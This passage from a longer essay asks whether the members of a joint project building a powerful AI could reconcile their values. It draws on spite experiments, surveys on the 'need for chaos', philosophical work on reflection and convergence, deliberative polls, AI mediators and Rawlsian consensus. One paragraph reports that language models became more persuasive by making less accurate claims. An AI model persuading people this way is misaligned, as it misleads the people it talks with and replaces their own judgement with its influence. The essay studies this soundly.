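But a person can be somewhat spiteful and still make a deal. Suppose that A and B each value their own share of the resources at its full size and dislike the other's share *k* times as much. Each will destroy the other's money whenever *k* is above 0 if doing so is free, and whenever *k* is above 0.25 if it costs 25 cents per dollar destroyed. In the race with a 40% chance of catastrophe, each expects 0.3(1 − *k*) from racing and 0.5(1 − *k*) from an equal split, so both prefer the split as long as *k*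 is less than 1. To identify people who could never accept an equal split, an experimenter would have to charge at least a dollar for every dollar destroyed.

The reason for the spite also matters. Someone who destroys a richer player's money because the gap seems unfair might be happy with an equal split. Someone who wants to be ahead would object to an equal split but might accept a title or other status. Only someone who enjoys the other player's loss would still want to destroy money whatever share they received.

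Some participants may have destroyed other people's money only because they thought the experimenter expected it. In *A simple stress test of experimenter demand effects*, about one in three people destroyed coupons they had been given when offered the chance. Spite is an unlikely explanation, since the coupons were their own. The rate is close to the 29% average for destroying other people's money, so part of what looks like nastiness could be obedience, curiosity or boredom. That doesn't easily explain why people destroyed much more when the victim couldn't identify them, since the experimenter's wishes were presumably the same in both cases.

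### Do some people want chaos?

Researchers can ask about much larger harms in surveys than they could allow in an experiment. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed a questionnaire to measure what they call the "need for chaos". It asks people, for example, whether they think society should be burned to the ground and whether they sometimes feel like destroying beautiful things. In eight studies of Americans, published together in 2023, people with high scores were more willing to share hostile political rumours, including rumours about both parties. The researchers think the need arises when people who want status feel shut out by society and hope to gain from disorder.

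On this account, many chaos-seekers want destruction as a means to something else, and a society or project that offered them respect might win them over. In 2021 the same researchers and three colleagues reported on surveys in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found people with high scores in all four countries. Some wanted to tear society down and rebuild it, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. Only the second group would be likely to have values opposed in the way that threatens a bargain. All four countries are rich and English-speaking, so the surveys are weak evidence of how common either group is elsewhere.

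It is also hard to know how many survey respondents mean what they say. Someone who is angry with politicians may agree that society should burn without wanting any actual destruction. Others tick boxes at random or enjoy shocking the researchers. Sean Westwood and colleagues found in 2022 that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated estimates of Americans' support for political violence.

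Careless answers distort the results most when the attitude is rare. Suppose 1% of people truly want destruction, and 4% of respondents pay no attention and agree with half of the statements. About 3% would then agree with a statement in favour of destruction, two thirds of them by accident. Researchers can remove some careless respondents by including questions with an obvious right answer, but this won't catch people who pay attention and lie, or sadists who see no reason to admit what they want.

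### From small stakes to large ones

A student who destroys a stranger's five dollars in an experiment may still be horrified by real suffering. Destroying so little is closer to a prank than to cruelty, and it leaves the victim no poorer than before the experiment. The limited evidence on large stakes suggests that people become less willing to hurt others at their own expense as the stakes rise. In 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported an ultimatum game in north-east India in which the largest sums were worth many months' wages. People often refused low offers when little money was at stake, but almost nobody did at the highest stakes. However, refusing even a small share of a fortune means giving up a lot of money, so the result doesn't show what people would do if they could cause great harm at no cost to themselves.

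A person in control of a very powerful AI might be in that position, with little reason to fear revenge or worry about their reputation. In the joy-of-destruction game, people held back less when nobody could tell what they had done. Someone who owned a galaxy could also burn a thousandth of their resources out of spite without feeling the loss. But a person with everything might no longer envy anyone, and envy may have caused some of the destruction in the laboratory.

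These two kinds of evidence can't be combined into an estimate of how many people would choose to make others suffer on a vast scale, because people in the games caused only trivial harm, and the surveys about vast harm recorded answers rather than behaviour. Both are also weak evidence about the people who would actually negotiate over an AI. Most participants were students or members of the public, whereas company founders and heads of government have spent years competing for power and may be more or less spiteful than average.

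## Do values come closer when people reflect and deliberate?

CEV would act on what people would want after reflection, so the disagreements recorded in surveys and games don't settle whether people's extrapolated values are compatible. A voter who says that divorce is never justifiable might change their mind after ten more years of thought, and so might a student who destroys a stranger's money in an experiment. If reflection led everyone to the same values, members of a joint project who disagree about nearly everything today could still trust an AI that followed any one member's extrapolated values. But if reflection made their values diverge, even members who agree now would have reason to worry about an AI that followed another member's extrapolated values.

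### Which disagreements would survive?

Some moral disagreements come from mistakes about facts. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. Others come from errors in reasoning that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Philosophers call a moral disagreement fundamental if it would remain after both sides had learned the relevant facts and stopped making such errors. Nobody can fully carry out this test, so researchers look for disagreements that ignorance and bad reasoning don't seem to explain.

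The philosopher Richard Brandt, who stayed with the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s, thought he had found a moral disagreement that did not rest on different factual beliefs. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954) he described Hopi children who caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Hopi adults saw little wrong with this, though many other Americans would have objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference, such as that birds feel no pain or that animals are rewarded after death for their suffering. He found none. If anything, the Hopi thought of animals as closer to humans than white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups had different attitudes to animal suffering itself.

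His evidence was thin for such a large conclusion. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1997 that outsiders can rarely be sure they understand what a practice means to the people involved. Bad reasoning on the American side could also explain part of the difference, since many who would have been shocked by the children's game ate meat from animals that had also suffered.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) would call a disagreement fundamental only after ruling out four "defusing explanations": the two sides believe different facts, one side is biased by its own interests, someone is reasoning badly, or the sides start from different background theories, such as religious ones. They applied this test to research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on honour in the American South. In one experiment, an accomplice bumped into male students at the University of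 Michigan and insulted them. The stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in insulted southerners and 33% in insulted northerners, compared with about 40% in students from both regions who were not insulted. In another study, employers received a letter from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man who had provoked him. Southern and western employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones.

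Doris and Plakias doubted that any of the four explanations accounted for this. Southerners and northerners agree about what an insult is, and neither group seems to reason worse than the other. But a hormone level shows how someone reacts, and they might not defend that reaction after thinking it over. The reaction may also depend partly on a factual belief. Nisbett and Cohen traced southern honour to herding communities, where a man who let an insult pass might lose his animals to thieves. Someone who still believes that unanswered insults invite attack could give up the code of honour on learning that the police now come when called.

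Hardly any real dispute clearly passes the test, so a project's members will often not know whether a disagreement is fundamental. They can still act on partial knowledge. If they disagree about euthanasia because they predict different effects, they can fund research. If they have already studied the same evidence and still disagree, more research is unlikely to help and they probably need to bargain.

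### The case for convergence

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) defines moral truth partly in terms of convergence. On his view, you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it. This version has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and coherent desires. Smith argues that fully rational people would all want the same things done in the same circumstances. He points out that moral argument has often produced agreement, for example about slavery, and that in disputes that remain unresolved, people have often deferred to a religious or other authority instead of reflecting freely. He accepts that if rational people didn't converge, there would be no moral facts of the kind he describes.

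Derek Parfit made a similar prediction about beliefs. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that people would hold similar moral views if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. In support, he argued that the best versions of three theories usually treated as rivals recommend the same principles, as if their defenders had been climbing one mountain from different sides. Followers of Kant ask which principles everyone could will to be universal laws, contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best. Parfit had to revise each theory to make them agree, and many followers of each would reject his revisions. He had also argued, in 1984, that non-religious ethics is a young subject, so its present disputes are weak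 evidence of where it will end up.

In *The Meaning of Right*, a 2008 post on LessWrong, Yudkowsky describes morality as a huge computation in each person's brain, which includes the arguments that would persuade them if they heard them. Because neurologically normal humans share a common psychology, he sees good reason to expect their values to overlap and to doubt that any present dispute is impossible to resolve. For example, if three people find a pie, it will occur to all of them that each could have a third. But he thinks a psychopath who wants the whole pie might accept a deal without coming to share anyone's values, and that no argument would sway a mind that only wants paperclips.

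Several readers accepted his account of morality but doubted that everyone's computation is the same. One imagined that Bob's consists of satisfying as many preferences as possible, and Sally's of following rules that everyone could adopt. Bob and Sally could then both be fully informed and rational, and still disagree. Another suggested that reflection might have two stable end points, wanting good lives for everyone or wanting one's own group to be ahead of all others. A third replied that a perfectly informed person would know everybody's life story, and that people rarely stay indifferent to someone they know that well. This is probably true of many people, but a torturer may know a great deal about his victim without caring about him.

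Past moral progress is weaker evidence than it seems that reflection brings values together. Forethought accepts that prevailing views have improved on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women, but offers explanations other than people reasoning their way to the truth. Liberal values may have spread because of which countries industrialised first and which won the Second World War. They may suit economies that need educated workers, in which case they could fade when AI does the work. Or countries may have become more alike because conformity makes trade easier and war less likely. We also judge the past by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved towards them.

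Past moral progress also often depended on people who could speak up for themselves, such as slaves, workers and women. Farmed animals can't protest, and Forethought notes that factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900, was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Someone could also design digital minds that never complain, even when mistreated. If complaints have driven much of our moral progress, that progress may not extend to the questions that matter most when a project decides what a powerful AI should do.

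### The case against

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks there is no independent truth for values to converge on. In a 2006 paper, she argued that natural selection shaped what humans care about by favouring whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not it matched any moral fact. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that they ought to kill another male's cubs. In later work, she argued that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values. On this view, a consistent Caligula who wanted above all to make others suffer, and had made no factual mistakes, would have no reason to stop.

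Street's argument is mainly about whether moral facts exist outside anyone's point of view. It doesn't show that humans will end up far apart, because we all share the ancestors who shaped us, but it does remove one reason to expect agreement. If two astronomers disagree about a planet's orbit, observations will eventually show that one of them is wrong. On Street's view, no independent moral facts could settle a disagreement between Caligula and his victims in this way, so if they converge, it will be because their starting points were already close enough.

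In a 2021 essay on idealised values, Carlsmith suggests that there may be no fact about what even a single person would want after ideal reflection. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements and regularly turns altruists into egoists. He now thinks of it as brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had shown him the truth. Whether he would be selfish after ideal reflection depends on whether that reflection includes reading the novel, and no fact about the world seems to decide that.

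Carlsmith considers letting the person choose how they will be idealised. But people may be torn about that too, and someone might choose a method that locks in their present errors. If their idealised self chooses the method instead, the definition is circular, and a brainwashed self will usually approve of the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't help much. If ten copies of Carlsmith think for a thousand years, he can always ask why it wasn't a hundred copies or a billion years.

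Carlsmith still thinks reflection can be useful. Few plausible versions of his future self would want to fill the universe with helium, so he can rule that out even if those versions disagree about much else. This suggests that members of a joint project could make modest use of extrapolation. They might be confident that nearly every reasonable way of reflecting would lead each of them to reject certain outcomes, even if they don't know which outcome any of them would like best.

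Nate Soares is more optimistic. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* quotes him as saying that it shouldn't matter who directs a superintelligence, because reflection should have a "path-independent attractor-well", meaning that people should end up in the same place whatever route they take. Another participant had called this literally false. Soares's defender replied that nobody expects people to agree about vanilla and chocolate, and that the universe has room for people to live different lives. That reply depends partly on abundance, because people don't need to want the same thing if each can have what they want. They would still need to accept one another's choices.

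### Does reflection work like a random walk?

Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill's essay for Forethought makes the most detailed case against expecting convergence. They use "WAM-convergence" (widespread, accurate and motivational) to mean that most people with power come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and are motivated to act on it. They think this is unlikely even in good conditions.

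They first argue that present agreement is misleading. Much of it concerns things, such as health, that people want for different ends, and this agreement will matter less once everyone has plenty. Two groups could each list the improvements they want, starting with an end to curable diseases and extreme poverty, and agree on every item near the top. Further down, they might reach an item that one group thinks is essential and the other thinks would ruin the future.

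People also have reasons to seem more alike than they are, because they can lose friends and trading partners over unusual moral views. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government put it under heavy pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If AI made people rich and safe enough to ignore their neighbours' opinions, they could stop hiding their differences. But the Mormon example shows that outward conformity can eventually change what people believe.

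Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start in the same place and each walk 10 metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People may agree today only because hardly anyone has reflected for long. Advanced technology could let people move further from their starting views by altering their own minds, for example by uploading themselves to computers and rewriting what they enjoy.

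A little arithmetic shows what this analogy assumes. Suppose two people start with the same views, and each period of reflection moves each of them one step in a random direction. After *n* steps, the average squared distance between them is 2*n*, so they are typically about √(2*n*) steps apart. That is 14 steps after 100 periods and 141 after 10,000. Now suppose that good arguments also pull both of them a tenth of the way towards the same point in each period, before the random step. If *G* is the average squared distance between them, each period changes it to

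0.81*G* + 2,

which settles at about 10.5. They then stay about 3.2 steps apart, however long they continue. The same would happen if they had started a thousand steps apart.

So a weak common pull is enough to keep people close together, and the dispute is over whether one exists. Forethought suggests two possible sources. The arguments for the correct moral view might be much stronger than those for any other, or the nature of good experiences might lead whoever has them to believe they are good. Either would pull on aliens and AIs as well as on people. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think it less likely that only humans would converge than that very different kinds of mind would, or that hardly anyone would. They think shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target.

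That last step doesn't seem to follow. Shared human preferences may well be too vague to pick out one ideal future, but they could still keep people's ideals fairly close together. How much this helps depends on how steeply a person's satisfaction falls as outcomes move away from their ideal, which is the question of fragility again.

### Would people act on what they learned?

Agreement about what is good helps only if people act on it. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, Forethought argues, reflection is more likely to lead people to the same moral beliefs. But it is less likely to change what they do, because the truth might seem strange or even alien to most people. Internalists think that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people who like their lives may avoid finding out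 what is right. Externalists think that a person can believe an act is wrong and not care, so society might discover the moral truth and ignore it.

People may also refuse to act on the values they would reach after long reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. They suspect that after countless years of thought, you would see no justification for favouring your partner over a stranger. You would probably still buy the present. Hearing the arguments might not change your mind, just as a lecture on online privacy would not have moved a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Wealth may not make people more altruistic either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion and could spend $800 billion a year without touching the principal, but give away only about $50 billion.

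Research on ethics teaching gives some support to both sides. In a 2014 survey of American professors by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. The two groups differed much less in what they ate, as 37% of the ethicists and 45% of the other professors had eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

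A later experiment found that argument can change behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charity. Each student read one article and attended a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. Campus restaurant receipts, available for 495 of the students, showed that the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The class may have changed the students' values, or taught them facts about farms that mattered to values they already had. The receipts don't show which of these happened, and they cover only one academic term, so they don't show whether the change lasted for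 years.

### How many questions would people have to agree on?

Anti-realists think there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes. If they are right, the goal of reflection is closer to what people already want, so people are more likely to act on its results. But Forethought thinks people are also less likely to reach the same results as each other, because ethics has many "free parameters", questions that people can't answer with facts or logic.

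Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of the countless possible experiences is best. People who care about more than pleasure would also have to agree on what else counts and how much of one good to give up for another. People can also differ over how to reflect, such as how much weight to give a simple theory that conflicts with a strong intuition, or how far they are willing to move from their original views.

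If two people had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 such questions, they would agree on all of them only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. In reality, their answers would be correlated. Someone who prefers simple theories would apply that preference to every question, so two people with similar temperaments would agree on everything more than 12% of the time.

Whether people need to agree on everything depends on what they are trying to achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how people could reach a future nearly as good as possible, which they believe is a very narrow target. A joint project can succeed with much less, since its members only need an outcome they all prefer to failure. They may be able to reach one through moral trade. The argument from free parameters is therefore strong evidence against a plan that extrapolates one member's values and assumes the others would agree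 with the result, but much weaker evidence that the members couldn't work together.

### The order of arguments

Another objection to CEV, raised by a LessWrong commenter in 2008, is that people might end up with different values depending on which arguments they hear first, or even on their mood when they hear them. If so, a person has no single set of extrapolated values, and whoever chooses the order of the arguments may determine which values the person ends up with.

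Defenders of CEV have made several replies. One is that people who knew about this effect would correct for it. Most of us don't want our values to depend on an accident of timing, so we would keep thinking until they stopped changing. Yudkowsky answered that an AI should consider the different possible orders and act only where most of them lead to the same conclusion. Another commenter accepted that different orders might lead to different conclusions but denied that this would be a disaster. He imagined a thousand copies of one thoughtful person living together and debating until a large majority agreed on a plan. He would be happy with the result of almost any such debate, even if another would have ended differently.

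Yudkowsky's answer is the most useful for a joint project, though it may leave the AI with little to do. The thousand copies might satisfy someone who trusts the person copied, but the other members would want to know who chose that person and who set the agenda. They could reduce the problem by having the AI simulate each member's reflection many times, with the arguments in random order. Forethought expects AI to let each person run billions of such processes. If nearly all of a member's runs reached the same conclusion, order would matter little for that member. If the runs reached many different conclusions, everyone would at least know that the member's views depended on the order.

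Experimental evidence goes against the first reply, that awareness is enough. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas to 324 professional philosophers, as well as to other academics and people outside universities. Some participants judged Footbridge (pushing the man) before Switch (diverting the rail car), and others judged them in the reverse order. Order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards to justify their answers.

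In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and consider how else the case might have been described. This didn't reduce the order effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these dilemmas, or had held a stable opinion before the study, were no more resistant. The facts of each case were the same in either order, so the change was in moral judgement. Neither study tested whether the change lasted beyond the session, and it may well have faded by the next day. The results show that training and a warning don't remove order effects. They leave open whether much longer reflection would, because a short pause is a poor substitute for years of reflection by someone who has seen the cases in every order.

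### Do people who reflect for a living agree?

Philosophers spend their careers on the arguments that CEV would have everyone consider, and they have access to much the same facts. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them on 100 philosophical questions, and 1,785 of the 7,685 they invited replied. On the most general moral question, respondents split almost evenly: about 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, which puts duties first, 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37% towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Moral realism had 62% support and anti-realism 26%, so philosophers also disagree about whether there is a moral truth to converge on.

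They agreed more about some particular cases. About 82% thought abortion is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 77% would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant illusions. On Switch, 63% would divert the rail car and 13% would not. On Footbridge, 56% would not push the man and 22% would. In the 42-country study of trolley problems, an average of 51% were willing to push him, though the two surveys used different wording.

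This is probably the best evidence that long reflection doesn't remove moral disagreement, but it has weaknesses. Philosophers have a professional incentive to disagree, since an argument that everyone accepts soon stops being worth publishing. Where they agree, it may be because people with certain views choose to study philosophy. Most respondents were men, and most worked in English-speaking or other Western countries. The survey also can't show how much individual philosophers changed their minds. Support for realism rose from 56% in 2009 to 62% in 2020, but the group invited had changed, so the rise may be partly due to who answered. A philosopher's career is also much shorter than the reflection proposed in CEV.

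### A weekend of deliberation

In September 2019, James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters, chosen to represent the electorate, to a hotel in Texas for a long weekend. The event, called America in One Room, was a deliberative poll, in which people answer a survey, study a balanced briefing, talk in small groups with trained moderators, question experts, and then retake the survey. The topics were immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of more than 800 people answered the surveys but did not attend.

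Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return fell from about 80% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from about 60% to 20%. Each party's feelings towards the other also warmed by more than ten points on a 100-point scale.

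These were changes in policy views and in feelings about opponents. A Republican who changed sides on deportation may have learned what it would cost, or met an immigrant in the group and liked them, while caring about law and fairness as much as before. The survey wasn't designed to separate these explanations. About a year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they voted and how closely they followed politics. So the weekend had a lasting effect, but the parties' policy views may not have stayed closer together.

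Deliberation can push people's views further apart. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Each discussion group came from one city, either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. After talking, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group agreed more with one another, and the two cities moved further apart. The groups had no balanced briefing and no opponents in the room. A project whose national teams reflected separately before meeting might get the same result.

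In 2013, Christian List and colleagues compared how people ranked policies before and after several earlier deliberative polls. After deliberating, people came closer to ranking the options along a single scale, such as from less to more public spending, with each person preferring options nearer their own favourite. They didn't generally agree more about which policy was best. But a shared scale makes group decisions easier, because the option in the middle can then beat every other in a majority vote. Deliberation may therefore help people with different values make decisions together, even if their values don't change.

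### An AI that looks for common ground

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions under which free discussion would lead to rational agreement. It works with small groups, typically of five. Each member writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the draft with the best predicted rankings overall. Members then criticise it, and the AI writes a revised version.

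Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. After the process, agreement within groups on the original question was about eight percentage points higher. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly broadly representative of the British population. The successful statements followed the majority but included the minority's concerns.

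The opinions that changed were again about policy, and the researchers measured them soon after people had read the statements. The experiments don't show that anyone's deeper values changed or that the new opinions lasted. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group could converge on an error. People may also endorse a statement because it is vague. Everyone in a group could support "We should protect children and respect parents" while still disagreeing about every actual law.

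Other research suggests that conversations with AI can change factual beliefs for longer. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. Moral disagreements that rest on false beliefs may therefore shrink if an AI supplies good evidence.

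An AI can also lead people to agree on something false. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models that were trying to persuade them. The methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate, and more than a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later. If a project's members all reflected with the help of one persuasive AI, they might converge because it had persuaded them, and their agreement would be weak evidence of what they would have concluded without it. They could check by using several AI advisers, trained by different teams in different ways, and seeing whether they still reached the same conclusions.

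### From hours to ideal reflection

None of these experiments comes close to ideal reflection. Participants learned a few facts and heard a few new arguments, whereas CEV concerns what people would want if they knew vastly more and had grown up further together. Participants also had to live with their neighbours afterwards, and may have moved towards the group to be polite.

The random-walk model shows why short studies provide so little evidence about the long run. With no common pull, two people who start together are typically 2.0 steps apart after two periods. With a pull of a tenth, they are 1.9 steps apart. An experiment would need a very large sample to detect that difference, but after 10,000 periods they are 141 steps apart without the pull and about 3 with it. A weekend in Texas covers at most the first period or two, so its results are compatible with almost any view about where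 reflection eventually leads.

Short studies are better at showing that a disagreement isn't fundamental than at showing that it is. If people stop disagreeing after a briefing and a fair hearing, and still agree in private months later, their dispute probably came from different beliefs about the facts or from misunderstanding each other. If they still disagree, they may have different values, or a weekend of discussion may have been too short.

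## Can people agree on rules for an AI without agreeing on values?

If reflection doesn't bring people's values together, a joint project may have to manage without shared values. Drivers who disagree about religion can still share a road because they all keep to the same side. Some philosophers and AI researchers think the members of a joint project could likewise keep their own values and agree only on rules for what the AI may do, or on a procedure for deciding. In a pure bargain, each party keeps its word as long as it benefits from doing so, whereas people who think a rule is fair may keep to it even when they could gain by breaking it.

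### The same rules for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a free society could stay stable when its citizens disagree about religion and morality. He came to think such disagreement was "effectively permanent", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*. His answer was an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens endorse the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons based on their own beliefs. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide for law students, gives the example of Catholics who accept these principles because of their natural law tradition and secular humanists who accept them for other reasons.

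Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, contrasted this kind of agreement with a modus vivendi, a truce that rests only on the parties' interests and lasts only while circumstances happen to favour it. In the earlier example, A and B each had a 30% chance of winning a race, and Nash's rule gave them equal shares. If A's chance later rises to 50% and B's falls to 10%, the same rule gives A a 70% share, so A has a reason to reopen the deal. But if A accepted equal shares because it believes, on religious or philosophical grounds, that it should treat others as equals, its better odds don't give it a reason to reopen the deal.

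*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies Rawls's ideas to AI. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not reliably convince everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it. He therefore looks for fair principles instead of true ones, and suggests that people might find them through an existing consensus, a choice made behind a "veil of ignorance", or voting and other ways of combining opinions.

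His main candidate for an existing consensus is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm. Scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. No country voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, although eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, South Africa and Saudi Arabia.

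Human rights would give an AI only part of a goal. Rights not to be attacked or imprisoned have wide support, but they only rule out certain actions. Fewer people accept rights to food and health care, which would give an AI something to aim for. Human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, and Gabriel thinks it is unclear how they would apply to an AI.

Gabriel also considers the ethical codes that companies, governments and other bodies have written for AI. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 of them and found five recurring principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. However, companies had written more of the codes than any other kind of organisation, and few came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America. People also disagreed about what the shared words meant. One person might call an AI fair if it treats applicants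 without bias, while another might think it also has to spread its benefits widely. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their position in it or their moral beliefs, so they cannot favour themselves. Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would forbid it to do things that benefit nobody. He is less sure that they would insist on human control and on sharing the benefits with the worst-off. He also expects them to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, such as a personal assistant and a system that runs public services.

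People behind the veil could still disagree. Suppose one rule for an AI gives one party 90 units of benefit and the other 10, while another rule gives each party 40. Someone with an even chance of being either party expects 50 units under the unequal rule and 40 under the equal one. Harsanyi thought that rational people would choose the rule with the highest average benefit, which here is the unequal one. Rawls thought they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position.

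*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a game with three computer-controlled players in which they harvested wood from separate plots, some with many more trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would work mainly on the dense plots, which would produce the most wood, or help the players with the worst plots. Participants who didn't know which plot they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew, and were more likely to stand by that choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk did.

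This is encouraging evidence about conflicts of interest, but the researchers hid only people's positions in the game, not their moral beliefs. A theocrat and an atheist would still know which they were. The theocrat might also see no reason to follow a rule they would have chosen only if they had forgotten about God.

### Adding up different views

Gabriel's remaining route comes from social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. The Marquis de Condorcet found a basic difficulty in the 18th century. Suppose a project has three members, who rank three possible goals for their AI:

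| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member 1** | Cure disease | Protect nature | Explore space |
| **Member 2** | Protect nature | Explore space | Cure disease |
| **Member 3** | Explore space | Cure disease | Protect nature |

Two of the three members prefer curing disease to protecting nature, two prefer protecting nature to exploring space, and two prefer exploring space to curing disease. If they vote between two goals and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the AI's goal.

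In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, every rule for combining people's rankings breaks at least one of a few mild conditions, one of which is that no single person always gets their way. A project could avoid this result by also counting how strongly each member feels, as CEV would, but it would then have to compare the strength of different members' feelings.

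Gabriel prefers discussion and voting to having an AI continuously add up people's wishes. A vote can make a decision legitimate, which gives the losers a reason to accept it. But people would first have to agree on whether individuals or states vote, and under what rules. He admits the same paradoxes could arise again at that stage.

### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

Judges often have to decide cases together despite disagreeing about morality. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argues that they do so through "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a result and a modest reason for it and leave the deeper questions open. For example, different people may support a law to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant might provide a medicine.

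Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, adds that when judges disagree about an abstract principle, they move to something more particular. Rawls was more interested in people who disagree about particular cases but can still agree on a principle. Both happen, but agreeing only on a principle may leave the harder decisions to someone else. Sunstein gives the example of American legislators who required regulations to be "feasible" or "reasonable" and left officials to decide what that meant. If the members of a joint project agreed only that their AI should be "beneficial", whoever ran it from day to day would have similar power over what the word meant.

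In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea to two groups who work on AI policy. One worries mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and the other about the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. Both could support limits on publishing research that is easy to misuse, one because it fears criminals and the other because it fears the open development of advanced AI. The two groups could also work together on rules for military AI and on countering disinformation.

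Stix and Maas think such agreements are useful when people need to act soon and can't settle their deeper dispute in time. They warn that an agreement may break down unexpectedly because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. A badly written agreement may commit people only to vague principles, so they neither settle their differences nor get anything done.

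A very powerful AI would make the first of these problems worse. If it could design any medicine from scratch, people who protect species for the sake of new drugs would lose their reason to. If it could also keep ecosystems stable with fewer species, only those who value species for their own sake would still support the law. An agreement that has held for decades might therefore fail as soon as the AI removed the practical reasons behind it. This kind of agreement suits the early stages of a project, such as safety tests and limits on access, better than the choice of a permanent goal.

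### Treating disagreement as permanent

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing. Most of them work at Google DeepMind but write in their own name. They compare the assumption to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers can drop that axiom and still get a consistent geometry, and Leibo and colleagues think AI researchers can likewise do without assuming convergence. Their paper's title, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, takes its image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing many different pieces together.

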